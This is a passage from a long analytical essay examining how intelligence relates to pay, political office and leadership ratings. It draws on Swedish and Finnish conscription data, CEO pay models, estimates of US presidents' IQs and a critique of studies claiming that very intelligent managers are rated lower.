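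Perhaps many of the ablest men never wanted the job. Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren’t necessarily the smartest in the company* reports this suggestion from an interview with Knüpfer, who thinks that they may not find the pressure and uncertainty worth the money. (The article also claims that each top executive has more than a hundred smarter people working under him. The study counted managers anywhere in Swedish business, and they had a better combination of the three traits, which doesn't necessarily mean they were more intelligent.)

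Occupational records show that, of the men with better traits than the median head of a large company, 33% worked in corporate management, 8% in IT, 7% in engineering, 6% in teaching or research and 5% in medicine. About a quarter had jobs that Statistics Sweden classes as low- or medium-skilled. Preferences probably explain much of this spread, because someone who trains as a doctor has usually ruled out running an industrial company.

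Preferences explain less about the third who went into management. These 18,000 men number more than 100 for every large company, and 3,610 of them already headed a smaller one. Adams and colleagues doubt that so many people would put up with a business career and then refuse its highest post. Some surely would, since the head of a 50-person firm may like it there. But there are about 24 heads of smaller companies for every large-company post, so nearly all of them would have to not want the job for it to go to a man with lesser traits.

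Other explanations are experience, contacts and early luck, the last two of which may also apply to top earners generally. A board appointing a chief executive can look at 25 years of results, and a test taken at 18 adds little to that.

### How much of an executive's pay goes with the traits

The median head of a large company earns more than 99.9% of men, although his combined traits put him only in the top 5%. Adams and colleagues estimated that heads of large companies earn about 12.5 times as much as men outside the executive and professional groups in the table, and 9.7 times as much as men with the same traits. The traits therefore account for a factor of about 1.3 (12.5 divided by 9.7).

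Measured as a share of the logarithm of pay, as Adams and colleagues do, the traits explain about a tenth of the premium. In the same analysis, the traits explain 17% of the premium for finance professionals and 23 to 29% for doctors, lawyers and engineers. A 2014 working paper by Adams and colleagues put the share for chief executives at "less than a quarter", which is consistent with the published estimates, which range from about 18% in small companies to 10% in large ones.

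Among the executives, average pay rises with each trait in nearly a straight line. One extra SD on the cognitive test goes with 13% more pay, one on the interview with 11% more, and one in height with 5% more. Adams and colleagues also divided the men with the top cognitive score into four groups, each covering about 1% of the population, to look for a point where intelligence becomes a handicap. A straight line still fitted well, which is further evidence against a threshold within the range of the test, although only about 500 executives can have been in the highest group.

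But the three traits together explain only about 7% of the variance in executives' pay. (Adams and colleagues report 9%, but that includes 2.4 points from differences between calendar years and enlistment years.) Company size explains at least 35%. About half of the traits' effect on pay arises because men with better traits run larger companies.

The traits also predict little about how executives manage. Adams and colleagues followed 1,683 men who moved from one company to another and compared their investment, acquisitions, borrowing, cash reserves, dividends and operating returns. Three of the 18 possible links between these measures and the three traits were statistically significant, compared with about one expected by chance. More intelligent executives borrowed more and bought more companies. They also had slightly lower operating returns, perhaps because companies in difficulty look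 for more able leaders.

### Small differences in talent and large differences in pay

Economists can explain high executive pay even if executives are not exceptional in measured traits, because in their explanation tiny differences in talent are worth millions. Suppose one manager would raise the value of any company by 0.02% more than another would. The better manager is then worth an extra $20 million to a company valued at $100 billion, and an extra $2 million to one valued at $10 billion. The larger company will outbid the smaller one for the better manager, which means paying at least $2 million more than the other manager gets.

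Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, extended this to a whole market. They ranked companies by size and managers by talent, with 1 as the highest rank. In their standard version, a manager of talent T adds C × S × T to a company worth S, where C is a constant. Total value is highest when the best manager runs the largest company, the second best runs the second largest, and so on. With two companies, matching them this way beats the reverse by

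C × (S₁ − S₂) × (T₁ − T₂),

which is positive whenever company 1 is larger and manager 1 more able. Competition then sets the pay at every step of the ranking. The difference in pay between two neighbouring managers must equal the difference in what they would add at a company of that size:

w′(n) = C × S(n) × T′(n),

where w(n) is the pay of the manager ranked n, and the dash means the change from one rank to the next. Adding up the steps from the bottom gives each manager's pay. Because companies get larger at each step, the same small gain in talent is worth more and more.

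Gabaix and Landier put numbers on this using the 500 largest American companies in 2004. The company ranked 250th was worth $25 billion, and the median pay among the 500 best-paid chief executives was $8.34 million. If that company could have had the best chief executive in the country for a year at no extra cost, its value would have risen by 0.016%, or about $4 million. But the best executive was paid 530% more than the one ranked 250th, or an extra $44 million, so hiring him would make sense for a much larger company but not for this one.

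The small effect doesn't depend on the details of the model. If a company worth $25 billion declines to hire a better executive who would cost $25 million more, its board must think that he would add less than 0.1% to its value. This assumes that boards bid what they think executives are worth, and it measures only what boards believe. Gabaix and Landier say that true talent must vary more than this, because boards have to judge it from noisy evidence such as past results. The comparison is also between people already at the very top, so the model doesn't imply that an average manager would do nearly as well.

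*The Difference That CEOs Make* (Terviö, 2008) inferred the value of talent from executives' pay and their companies' market values. It also found that differences in ability are small, and that pay varies mainly because companies differ. Gabaix and Landier quote dollar figures from a 2003 version of the paper, which used the 1,000 largest companies in 1999. If all their chief executives had been only as able as the 1,000th most able, the economy would have lost $25 to $37 billion a year, while the executives earned $5 billion in total. At the 500th largest company, the most able executive would have been worth about $10 million more than the 1,000th.

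The model explains some changes in executive pay but not others. As it predicts, the market value of large American companies and the pay of their chief executives both grew about sixfold between 1980 and 2003. A later test, *CEO Pay and Firm Size* by Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, found that company values fell by 17% and pay by 28% between 2007 and 2009, and that values then rose by 19% and pay by 22% by 2011. But from 1936 to 1970 executive pay hardly changed, even though companies grew. The 530% is also not an independent prediction, because Gabaix and Landier chose the shape of the talent distribution to match the observed link between company size and pay.

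Overpayment could produce a similar pattern. In the same model, if a tenth of companies decide to pay twice as much as others of their size, the rest have to compete and pay doubles for all chief executives. High pay may therefore reflect a few careless boards as well as scarce talent.

Deaths in office show more directly how much chief executives differ, because most other changes of leadership come when much else is changing too. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Good and Bad CEOs* (2023) describes a study that compares chief executives who died in office with their successors, using the changes in company value and performance that followed. Adams and colleagues cite an early version of the study as evidence that chief executives make a difference to their companies.

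The Swedish data fit part of the assignment model, since men with better traits run larger companies. But if intelligence, character and height were the talent that companies bid for, the link between company size and pay should be weaker among men with the same traits, and it is almost unchanged. A company with 10% more assets pays its chief executive about 2.4% more in the general comparison and 2.3% more among men with equal traits. Boards must therefore be paying for something else, which could be a record of success, knowledge of the industry or a reputation that owes a good deal to luck.

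### Judging American executives by their colleges

American figures seem to show a far more intelligent business elite. In *Investigating America's elite* (2013), Jonathan Wai had no test scores for the heads of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, so he inferred their ability from where they had studied. He did the same for American billionaires. Adams and colleagues report his estimate that 38.6% of the Fortune 500 heads had attended a school whose required test scores "likely places them in the top 1% of ability". Only 17% of the heads of large Swedish companies were in the top 4%, so the share in the top 1% must be smaller.

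Fortune 500 companies are larger on average than the Swedish ones, but that can't account for much of the gap. In Sweden, a tenfold increase in a company's assets goes with about 2.4 more IQ points for its chief executive. At that rate, the chief executives of American companies twenty times as large would have an average IQ of about 119. If their scores varied as much as Swedish chief executives' scores, their average would have to be about 132 for 38.6% of them to exceed 135, where the top 1% begins.

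The inference from colleges is a more likely source of the difference. A college's typical score is a poor guide to any one student's ability. If the students at a selective college have an average IQ of 135, about half of them are below the top 1%. If executives who went to such colleges are typical of the students there, Wai's 38.6% drops to about 19%. Some may be below the typical student, because American colleges also admit people for their sporting talent or their family's connections and money. The method also misses able executives who couldn't afford such a college or chose one near home, which makes its estimate too low.

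A famous college may also help its students become chief executives, whatever their ability, through its name and the people they meet there. Its graduates would then be common at the top of American business even if boards ignored intelligence. The Swedish scores don't have this problem because the men took the test before university.

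## Politicians and presidents

The Swedish enlistment tests cover politicians as well as chief executives. Swedish parties have to report the identity number of every candidate, and Dal Bó and colleagues used these numbers to link military, tax and family records to more than 200,000 people who ran for municipal or national office between 1982 and 2010. About 50,000 of them won a seat. The records also cover losing candidates, siblings and ordinary citizens, so researchers can compare politicians with each of these groups.

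Sweden's parliament has 349 members. Its 290 municipalities have about 13,000 councillors, who are responsible for schools, child care and elderly care. Nearly all councillors keep their ordinary jobs. The main exception is the mayor, who chairs the council's board on a full-time salary. Swedes commonly consider this post more influential than an ordinary seat in parliament.

Dal Bó and colleagues measured competence by the cognitive score, the leadership score (available only for men with a cognitive score of 5 or more) and earnings relative to similar people. Only the earnings score covers women, and it excludes what people earn as full-time politicians.

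### Mayors, legislators and doctors

The table shows averages for 2011. The IQ figures use the male population's mean of 5.1 and SD of 1.9 on the cognitive scale.

| Group | Cognitive score | SDs above the average man | IQ | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (SEK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council candidates who lost | 5.5 | 0.2 | 103 | 5.5 | 286,000 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 0.4 | 106 | 5.8 | 379,000 |
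| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 109 | 6.4 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 110 | 6.6 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 staff | 5.8 | 0.4 | 106 | 6.1 | 676,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 staff | 6.2 | 0.6 | 109 | 6.4 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more staff | 6.7 | 0.8 | 113 | 6.8 | 1,926,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 113 | 6.5 | 568,000 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 115 | 5.9 | 530,000 |
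| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 118 | 6.5 | 640,000 |

Mayors have the same average scores as the heads of medium-sized companies but earn about a third less. Doctors average 9 IQ points more than mayors but earn slightly less. The heads of the largest companies average only 4 points more than mayors but earn nearly three times as much. The averages for mayors and members of parliament come from fewer than 200 men each, so the one-point gap between them means little.

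Average cognitive scores rise at every step of a political career. Over the six elections from 1991 to 2010, they were 5.6 for losing council candidates, 6.0 for councillors, 6.4 for mayors and 6.7 for members of parliament, which correspond to IQs of about 104, 107, 110 and 113. The averages for mayors and members of parliament are higher than those for 2011, perhaps because the test records start with men born in 1951. Nobody with a score was older than 40 in the 1991 election, so any mayor with a score that year had risen unusually fast.

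Politicians stand out even more on the earnings score. Mayors are one SD above the population and members of parliament 1.4 SDs above it, and women in politics are at least as strongly selected as men. These results contradict a well-known economic argument that politics attracts less able people because they have less income to give up. Pay still makes some difference, since municipalities that pay their mayors more have abler candidates at the top of the party lists. But politicians in parties with almost no chance of winning a full-time post also score well above average, which suggests that many able people enter politics for reasons other than money.

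Parties do much of the selecting, because Swedes vote mainly for party lists and the candidates at the top get the seats. Average ability falls from the top of the list to the bottom, more steeply where the two main blocs are closely matched. Party members spend years in meetings together before an election, so they have time to find out who argues well.

### How strong a link these averages imply

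People have since quoted the averages in debates about AI. The rule from the first section, that expected intelligence is r × k, gives a better idea of how strongly intelligence is linked to political success than the averages alone, which can easily suggest that intelligence hardly matters. Suppose all seven million Swedish adults are ranked by political success, with the members of parliament at the top. Members of parliament are about one adult in 20,000, and on a normal curve the top 1 in 20,000 average about 4.1 SDs above the mean. Their test scores average 0.84 SD above the mean, so r is 0.84 / 4.1, or about 0.2. For councillors, who are far more numerous, the same calculation gives 0.15.

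These correlations are similar to the one between intelligence and income. With a correlation of 0.2, a man with an IQ of 130 is about five times as likely to sit in parliament as a man with an IQ of 100. For doctors the correlation is about 0.4, which is to be expected because the profession admits people largely on their school grades. "Political success" in this calculation includes wanting a political career, and most people of any ability don't want one.

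### Brothers and fathers

Councillors score higher than their own siblings, which suggests that coming from a privileged family only partly explains their high scores. Dal Bó and colleagues found that the gap in cognitive scores between councillors and their siblings was 70% as large as the gap between councillors and the population. The figure was 78% for the leadership score and 74% for the earnings score. In IQ terms, councillors are about 7 points above the average man and 5 points above their own brothers.

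The 70% is more than selection on scores alone would produce. Swedish brothers' scores correlate at 0.47, so if parties chose councillors purely on their own test scores, the brothers would have 47% of the councillors' advantage. They have only 30%. If family connections had brought the councillors their seats, the brothers should have had more than 47%.

The fathers' incomes support the same conclusion. In 1979, the fathers of future councillors were spread almost evenly over the income scale. The fathers of mayors and members of parliament were nearly as representative, while those of doctors and the heads of large companies were much more often at the top. The spread is even partly because the parties draw their politicians from different income groups. Conservative politicians tend to have well-off fathers, Social Democrats have fathers with middling incomes, and many Center Party politicians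 are children of low-income farmers.

Councillors from poorer homes are more strictly selected, which limits how much recruiting them could lower the average score. Among all men, those with fathers in the top quarter of incomes score 0.45 SD higher than those with fathers in the bottom quarter. Councillors from the bottom quarter outscore other men from that quarter by 0.50 SD, while councillors from the top quarter outscore other men from theirs by 0.39 SD. The gap between the two groups of councillors is therefore smaller, at about 0.34 SD, or 5 IQ points.

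Dal Bó and colleagues call the result an "inclusive meritocracy", but only a quarter of the mayors were women and fewer than 3% were born abroad. Persson (2020), *Political Economics II*, a set of lecture slides by one of the study's co-authors, reports that politicians of the Sweden Democrats, an anti-immigration party, have lower ability than those of other parties. The party's growth gave more representation to groups that had little, such as people without steady work, but weakened the selection of able politicians.

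### Finnish voters choosing individuals

Finland is a useful comparison because its parties have less control over who wins. They list their candidates alphabetically, and each voter picks one person. A typical municipality has 76 candidates, and it isn't obvious that voters can identify the able ones. Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection*, linked the Finnish military tests to six municipal elections between 1996 and 2017. The table shows how far male candidates scored above the average man, in SDs.

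| Test or trait at about 18 | Candidates who lost | Elected councillors |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern puzzles | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Verbal reasoning | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Leadership motivation | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Dutifulness | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Achievement striving | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Energy | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Sociability | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Self-confidence | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Deliberation | 0.04 | 0.17 |

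Jokela and colleagues found that selection on the army's general intelligence score was very similar to selection in Sweden. On the separate tests, councillors scored about 5 IQ points above the average man in verbal reasoning and arithmetic, but less than 2 points above him on the pattern puzzles. Among men with equal scores on everything else, those who did better on the puzzles were slightly less likely to run for office or win.

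Wanting to lead mostly predicts who runs for office, while energy and dutifulness are stronger predictors of who wins. Dutifulness means how closely a man follows social norms, such as whether he would return extra change to a shop. Future politicians differed from other men by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on the questionnaire's built-in check for flattering answers, which suggests they didn't exaggerate their virtues much more than other men did.

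Finnish voters may choose well because many of them know the candidate they vote for. In a survey after the 2017 local election, about half said they knew their candidate personally, and fewer than one in ten had learned of the candidate through the campaign. Personal acquaintance can't help as much in national elections, yet the smaller sample of parliamentary candidates and members scored even higher, especially on the personality traits.

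Jokela and colleagues also tested whether more able councillors govern better. They used close contests between candidates of the same party, where a few votes decide who gets the last seat, so the result is nearly random. Councils that gained members with high leadership motivation later had healthier finances. Members with high cognitive scores seemed to have a similar effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

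### Leaders who prefer weak colleagues

A party's selection of able people can fail if its leaders feel threatened by them. Besley, Folke and colleagues (2017), in *Gender quotas and the crisis of the mediocre man*, model a leader of competence l who decides what share r of the party's other candidates will be competent. Good candidates help the party win the election, but they are also more likely to replace the leader afterwards. The leader's expected payoff is

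e × Q(l − r) + P(αl + (1 − α)r − v).

Q is the chance of surviving as leader, which grows with the leader's lead over the others, and e is how much the leader values the post. P is the chance of winning the election, α is the leader's weight in the party's overall competence, and v is the competence of the rival party. The leader adds good candidates until the next one would cost as much in lost security as it gains in votes:

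e × q(l − r) = (1 − α) × p,

where q and p are the rates at which the two chances change. A leader who is far ahead of the others loses little security by adding one more able colleague, so q is small. For a leader who is barely ahead, the same addition is dangerous. The model therefore predicts that mediocre leaders will choose mediocre followers.

Swedish municipal elections from 1982 to 2014 fit this prediction. Local parties whose top three politicians were more competent had more competent councillors after the next election. Besley and colleagues called politicians mediocre if their earnings score was below the median for their party's elected members. Men above the median scored only 0.14 SD higher on the cognitive test than those below it, or about 2 IQ points. But the result was just as strong when the researchers measured the followers by their enlistment scores.

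The correlation between leaders' and followers' competence has other possible explanations, such as able people enjoying each other's company. It also disappears when each local party is compared only with itself at other times, so some of it may reflect lasting differences between branches. Better evidence comes from unexpected election results, which change how many competent followers are elected after the leader has already drawn up the list of candidates. Electing a larger number of competent followers made a mediocre leader less likely to keep the post.

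In 1993, the Social Democrats' national board ordered every local branch to alternate men and women on its candidate lists, which left fewer places for men and disturbed existing alliances. Where the share of women rose by an extra 10 percentage points, the share of men who were competent rose by 4.4 points, and the women were no less competent than before. Mediocre male leaders left, and their successors picked better candidates. The improvement lasted for about three elections and had disappeared by 2014.

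If this account is right, high ability can sometimes hold back a political career, because the person who controls promotion has a reason to fear it. Able politicians would then benefit from hiding their ability or joining a party with a secure leader. In the Swedish data, able politicians still rise on average.

### The estimated IQs of American presidents

Psychologists have tried to infer the intelligence of US presidents from biographies, because the presidents never took a common intelligence test. The best-known estimates are in *Presidential IQ, openness, intellectual brilliance, and leadership* (Simonton, 2006), which covers all 42 men from George Washington to George W. Bush.

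Simonton combined three older sets of ratings. The first was the psychologist Catharine Cox's 1926 estimates of the IQs of eight presidents, based on what they had achieved at given ages. A boy of 8 who wrote like a typical boy of 12 would get an IQ of 150 by this method, but modern IQs use a different scale. The second set rated 39 presidents on what Simonton calls Intellectual Brilliance. According to Grunge's *Jimmy Carter's IQ Might Surprise You*, which quotes the paper, the rating process began with descriptions of character taken from biographies, with names and other identifying details removed. Business Insider's *The 15 smartest US presidents of all time* lists some of the adjectives that counted, including "wise", "inventive" and "curious". The third set rated 32 presidents on openness to experience, one of the Big Five traits.

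A statistical procedure then filled the gaps. It estimates how the three ratings are related, predicts the missing values from that relation, re-estimates the relation from the completed data, and repeats this until the values barely change. Only eight presidents had an IQ estimate to begin with, so the "IQ" of the other 34 is a prediction from brilliance and openness, and the conversion into IQ points depends on those eight. The last three presidents on the list, including George W. Bush, also lacked brilliance ratings because they took office too late to be included in them.

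The estimates are correspondingly imprecise. According to *Presidential IQ* (Reeves, 2006), Simonton gave four estimates for each president, and newspapers mostly used the one for ages 18 to 26. History News Network reports a range of 165 to 175 for John Quincy Adams, the highest of any president, and 107.8 to 139.9 for Warren Harding. Harding's range spans more than two standard deviations, from above average to the top half of one percent.

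Simonton then compared the estimates with experts' ratings of how well each president had led the country. *A high IQ for a Prez ain't THAT important* (Inductivist, 2009), an anonymous blog post about the study, gives correlations of 0.31 to 0.35. At 0.35, estimated IQ would account for about 12% of the variance in rated greatness. With only 42 presidents, a correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value from about 0.03 to 0.58, even if every IQ estimate were exact. Individual cases vary. The Wilson Quarterly's *Smart and Smarter* notes that Adams lost office after a single term, while Ulysses S. Grant, who had the lowest estimate, had won the Civil War.

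Hindsight is a more serious problem than the small numbers. Biographers know how a presidency turned out before they describe the president's mind. Calling him "wise" is partly a judgment of his decisions, and that judgment stays in the description after his name is removed. A small amount of this bias is enough to produce the whole result. Suppose that true intelligence has no connection with performance, that the experts' ratings measure only reputation, and that reputation accounts for 11% of the variance in the IQ estimates. The correlation between the estimates and the ratings would then be √0.11, or 0.33.

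A survey of 719 experts, cited in slides by Simonton at UC Davis (2018), averages out their individual quirks but not any bias they share from reading much the same history. Such bias could strengthen the correlation, while noise in the IQ estimates weakens it, as does the fact that everyone in the sample was able enough to become president. The true correlation could therefore be higher or lower than 0.33, and the presidential data can't show which.

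Simonton (2018) argues in *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance*, a review of this research, that pure intelligence isn't enough to make a great president. He treats IQ, brilliance and openness as separate though related. In a model described in the slides, brilliance is one of six predictors that together explain 83% of the variance in rated greatness. The other five are years in office, years at war, assassination, scandal and having been a war hero. Several of these are things that happen to a president, and years in office are partly a result of doing well. Six irrelevant predictors would also explain about 15% of the variance among 40 presidents by chance, and more if a researcher had picked them from a longer list.

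### Power without elections

All these politicians needed votes, and most also needed a party to nominate them. People have also gained power by inheriting it, seizing it in a coup, winning a civil war or advising a ruler from behind the scenes. The Nordic registers and the presidential ratings don't measure how much intelligence helps with any of these. The closest case is Grant, who won a civil war, but he did so as a general under an elected government, and his low IQ estimate is among the least trustworthy figures in this research.

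The correlation could be higher for power gained by force, because a plotter needs to plan in secret and outguess a few opponents rather than appeal to thousands of voters. It could also be lower, if coups depend mainly on who commands the troops nearest the capital. To find out, researchers would need test scores for everyone who tried to take power, but those who fail often end up dead, in prison or in exile without leaving any scores.

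## Managers rated by the people they lead

Company managers are much easier to study than failed plotters because they can take a twelve-minute intelligence test and their subordinates can rate how they lead. These ratings also provide evidence, which income registers can't, on whether people are less willing to follow someone much cleverer than themselves.

### Intelligence and leadership in 151 samples

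*Intelligence and leadership* (2004), a meta-analysis of 151 samples by Judge, Colbert and Ilies, found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correction for range restriction. Someone 2 SDs above average in intelligence would be near the 66th percentile of leaders by the first figure and the 71st by the second.

"Leadership" here covers both emergence, which means that a group comes to treat someone as its leader, and effectiveness, which means how well that person then leads. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a review that compares four meta-analyses on these outcomes, reports correlations with intelligence of around 0.20, with little difference between studies.

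The way researchers measure intelligence makes more difference. Judge and his colleagues found that intelligence correlated more strongly with leadership when people rated how intelligent a leader seemed than when the leader took a test. Tested intelligence correlated only 0.17 with ratings of effectiveness. Followers who admire a manager may also think he is intelligent, so perceived intelligence may partly measure popularity.

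The meta-analysis found that intelligence correlated equally strongly with objective and perceived leadership. *Being Smart Is Not Enough*, a later article, reports that ability predicts measured results, such as a team's output, better than it predicts ratings. Both findings could be right if some of the pooled ratings came from people who had also judged the leader's intelligence, since that would inflate the correlation with perceived leadership. The article also reports that ability predicts success less well among leaders than among other workers.

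These correlations also don't show what intelligence adds to other traits. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) point out that personality traits correlate with effectiveness at 0.16 to 0.24, about as strongly as intelligence does, and that the earlier meta-analyses never analyzed the two together.

### Simonton's model of the leader who is too clever

The relationship behind a correlation of about 0.2 could be curved. Simonton, the psychologist who estimated the presidents' IQs, published a theory in 1985 that predicts a best level of intelligence for a leader. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) explains the theory as four models, each adding an assumption to the one before.

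In the first model, only ability matters. People accept a leader who solves problems better than they do, so influence grows with the share of the group that the leader outscores. In a group with an average IQ of 100 and an SD of 15, a leader with an IQ of 100 outscores 50% of the group, one with 115 outscores 84%, and one with 130 outscores 98%. Above the average, each additional IQ point adds less influence than the one before, but never reduces it.

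The second model adds the assumption that members more than about one SD below the leader can't follow the leader's arguments, so only those within that distance count. If z is the leader's distance above the group's mean in SDs, and Φ(z) is the share of the group below that point, the leader reaches Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) of the group. This share is largest, at 38%, when z is 0.5.

The third model adds criticism. Members who are more intelligent than the leader can find fault and offer themselves as rivals. Subtracting their share gives

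influence = Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) − [1 − Φ(z)].

| Leader's IQ | Less intelligent members who can follow | More intelligent members | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.1% | 50.0% | −15.9 |
| 107.5 | 38.3% | 30.9% | +7.4 |
| 115 | 34.1% | 15.9% | +18.3 |
| 118 | 30.6% | 11.5% | +19.1 |
| 130 | 13.6% | 2.3% | +11.3 |
| 145 | 2.1% | 0.1% | +2.0 |

To find the peak exactly, let φ(z) be the height of the normal curve at z. The difference stops growing where 2φ(z) = φ(z − 1), and solving this gives

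z = ½ + ln 2 = 1.19,

or an IQ of about 118. Influence falls beyond that point because the leader loses followers faster than rivals. But a leader with an IQ of 145 still does better than one with an IQ of 100, who has half the group as potential rivals. Even in this model, being far too clever is less of a handicap than being average.

In the fourth model the peak moves with the group, so that a group with a higher average needs a more intelligent leader.

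The figure of 1.2 SDs depends on the convenient assumptions that a member 14 points below the leader understands everything while one 16 points below understands nothing, and that each rival cancels exactly one follower. If each rival cancelled two, the peak would be at ½ + ln 3, or 1.6 SDs. Simonton allows for some of this by distinguishing kinds of groups. Where members mainly want emotional support and good relations, rivals hardly matter and the best leader is only half an SD above the mean. Where they care only about solving the problem, the first model applies and there is no peak.

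### A test with European managers

Antonakis and Robert House collected data over six years on 379 middle managers, 351 of them from seven multinational companies and the rest from executive courses. The managers worked in 30 countries, more than a third of them in Switzerland. Their average age was 38, and about a quarter were women.

The managers took the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a 12-minute test of general intelligence, under supervision at the start of a workshop. The test was in English, a second language for most of them, so some of the differences in score may reflect fluency. For logistical reasons, the team gave the test on eight of 16 occasions, and only 171 managers, from four firms, had complete data. They averaged 25.3 points, with an SD of 6.2. Doubling the score and adding 60 gives an approximate IQ, which puts their average at about 111.

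Antonakis and colleagues asked the company's personnel office for about twelve raters per manager, so that managers couldn't pick their friends. Most raters were subordinates, and the others were peers and the manager's own boss. In all, 2,905 people answered anonymously, nearly eight per manager. The raters agreed only moderately, and the average rating had a reliability of about 0.6.

The questionnaire covered 13 styles of leadership. Ten are typical of effective leaders. Five of these are aspects of transformational leadership, and four are aspects of instrumental leadership, such as setting a strategy and removing obstacles from subordinates' work. The tenth is rewarding people for meeting agreed goals. The other three styles are typical of ineffective leaders: watching for mistakes, stepping in only after something has gone wrong, and avoiding decisions altogether.

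For each leadership style, the analysis added the square of the test score to a straight-line model, as the search for thresholds in British and American careers had done. If b is the coefficient on the score and c is the coefficient on its square, a curve with a negative c peaks at −b / (2c) SDs from the mean score. The model also included age, sex, the Big Five personality traits, company, country and year.

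The squared term was negative and significant for eight of the ten effective styles, one of them only at the 10% level. On average, the ratings peaked at 30.05 points, an IQ of 120. The model had predicted 124, a difference within sampling error. At 35 points (an IQ of 128 according to the article, though its formula gives 130), the ratings were falling significantly on average. The decline at that score was significant at the 5% level for three of the eight styles when each was tested separately.

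Antonakis and colleagues also predicted that managers far above or below the best IQ would show more of the three ineffective styles, but they found no such pattern. Fradera (2017), in *Very intelligent people make less effective leaders*, a digest for the British Psychological Society, concludes that very clever managers weren't falling into bad habits but "struggling to use the good ones". The failed prediction also counts against the theory, since we might expect a leader whom followers can't understand to seem absent or unhelpful.

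The slopes and the peak in the accepted manuscript are slightly inconsistent. The slope of a quadratic curve changes at a constant rate, so if the average slope is 0.33 at the mean score and −0.61 at 35 points, it should reach zero at about 28.7 points, an IQ of 117. If the peak is at 30 points, the slope at 35 should be about −0.35, little more than half as steep as reported.

### Whether the ratings really fall

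Very few managers scored high enough to show a decline. If the 171 scores follow a normal curve, about 38 managers scored beyond the peak and about ten scored above 35 points. Scientific American's *Why People Dislike Really Smart Leaders* says all 379 managers took the test, which makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

The squared term is a bigger problem. A squared curve can't rise and then level off, because its slope keeps changing at the same rate. If the data rise steeply among low scorers and then flatten, the best-fitting curve has to turn down somewhere. In *Bending Over Backwards* (2025), the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn demonstrates this with a study of AI use and creativity. When he removed the people who used AI least, the apparent decline among those who used it most disappeared.

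The same thing could have happened with the managers. Suppose that ratings rise in a straight line up to some score, k SDs from the mean, and are flat from there on. For normally distributed scores, the best-fitting squared curve peaks at

Φ(k) / φ(k) SDs above the mean.

With k at −0.73, an IQ of about 102, the peak is 0.76 SD above the mean, exactly where the managers' ratings peaked. So if intelligence improved a manager's ratings up to an IQ of 102 and made no difference above it, the analysis would still show a peak at 120 and a decline beyond it.

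Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, proposes a better test. It fits one straight line to the low scores and another to the high ones, and accepts an inverted U only if the first line rises, the second falls and both slopes are statistically significant. He chooses the dividing point with a procedure he calls Robin Hood, which gives more of the data to whichever line has the weaker evidence. In some of his simulations, regressions with a squared term found a U-shape in every sample, although the true curve only rose. An early version of the two-lines test gave false positives in about 20% of samples when one part of the data was much noisier than the other. Simonsohn fixed this by using standard errors that allow for unequal noise.

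In a comment on *Noted psychology researchers and methods skeptics Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn write* (2014), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, a reader objected that two separate lines leave an implausible jump in the middle and that a single bent line would be simpler. Simonsohn answers that the lines are meant to estimate the average slope on each side, not to describe the data well. Forcing them to meet would let the steep side affect the other, which is the same problem the squared curve has.

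The two-lines test probably could not establish whether ratings decline beyond the peak with this sample of managers. If the published peak is right, the correlation between intelligence and ratings among the 38 managers beyond it should be only about −0.18, but with 38 people a correlation must reach about −0.32 to be statistically significant. Detecting the decline reliably would take about 240 managers beyond the peak, or roughly 1,100 in all.

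Antonakis and colleagues checked their result by removing an unusual observation, giving more weight to managers with more raters, and dropping the controls for company, country and year. Most of the curves remained. They also predicted each manager's ratings from everyone else's data, and the errors were 11% larger when they left intelligence out. These checks make it less likely that the result is pure noise. But each one either still fits a squared curve or compares that curve with a model that leaves out intelligence, so none can show whether ratings fall or level off at high intelligence.

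The agreement with Simonton's theory is also less impressive than it first appears. Antonakis told EHS Today, a trade magazine, that he "nearly fell off my chair" on finding that a theory from 1985 predicted the pattern already visible in his data. But the prediction of a peak at 124 required two further assumptions. The team assumed that the subordinates, whom nobody had tested, had an average IQ of 106, the norm for office workers, and that the managers' work was evenly divided between tasks and relationships. After finding the peak at 120, Antonakis and colleagues suggested that these managers leaned towards relationships, for which the theory predicts a peak as low as 115, so almost any peak between 115 and 124 would have fitted.

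Nobody seems to have published a direct replication by 2026. In the closest large body of evidence, Brown and colleagues found no level at which more intelligence began to harm people's careers, but they didn't study ratings by subordinates. The managers' data give fair evidence that ratings rise more slowly at higher levels of intelligence, but only weak evidence that they fall.

### Managers who had already won promotion

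All the managers in the study had already reached middle management, and people can be promoted that far for their intelligence or for their skill with people. The cleverest of these managers may therefore be worse with people than the rest, even if the two traits are unrelated in the general population. This effect is known as Berkson's paradox.

Selection alone would produce a different curve, though. Suppose intelligence and social skill are unrelated in the population, and firms promote everyone whose two scores add up to more than 1.5 SDs. Promoted people of average intelligence would then average 1.9 SDs above the mean in social skill. That figure drops to 1.1 for those 1 SD above the mean in intelligence, 0.5 at 2 SDs and 0.1 at 3 SDs. Social skill drops fastest at the lower end of this range, so selection would depress the slope of the ratings most among the least intelligent managers,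 but Antonakis and colleagues found ratings rising fastest there.

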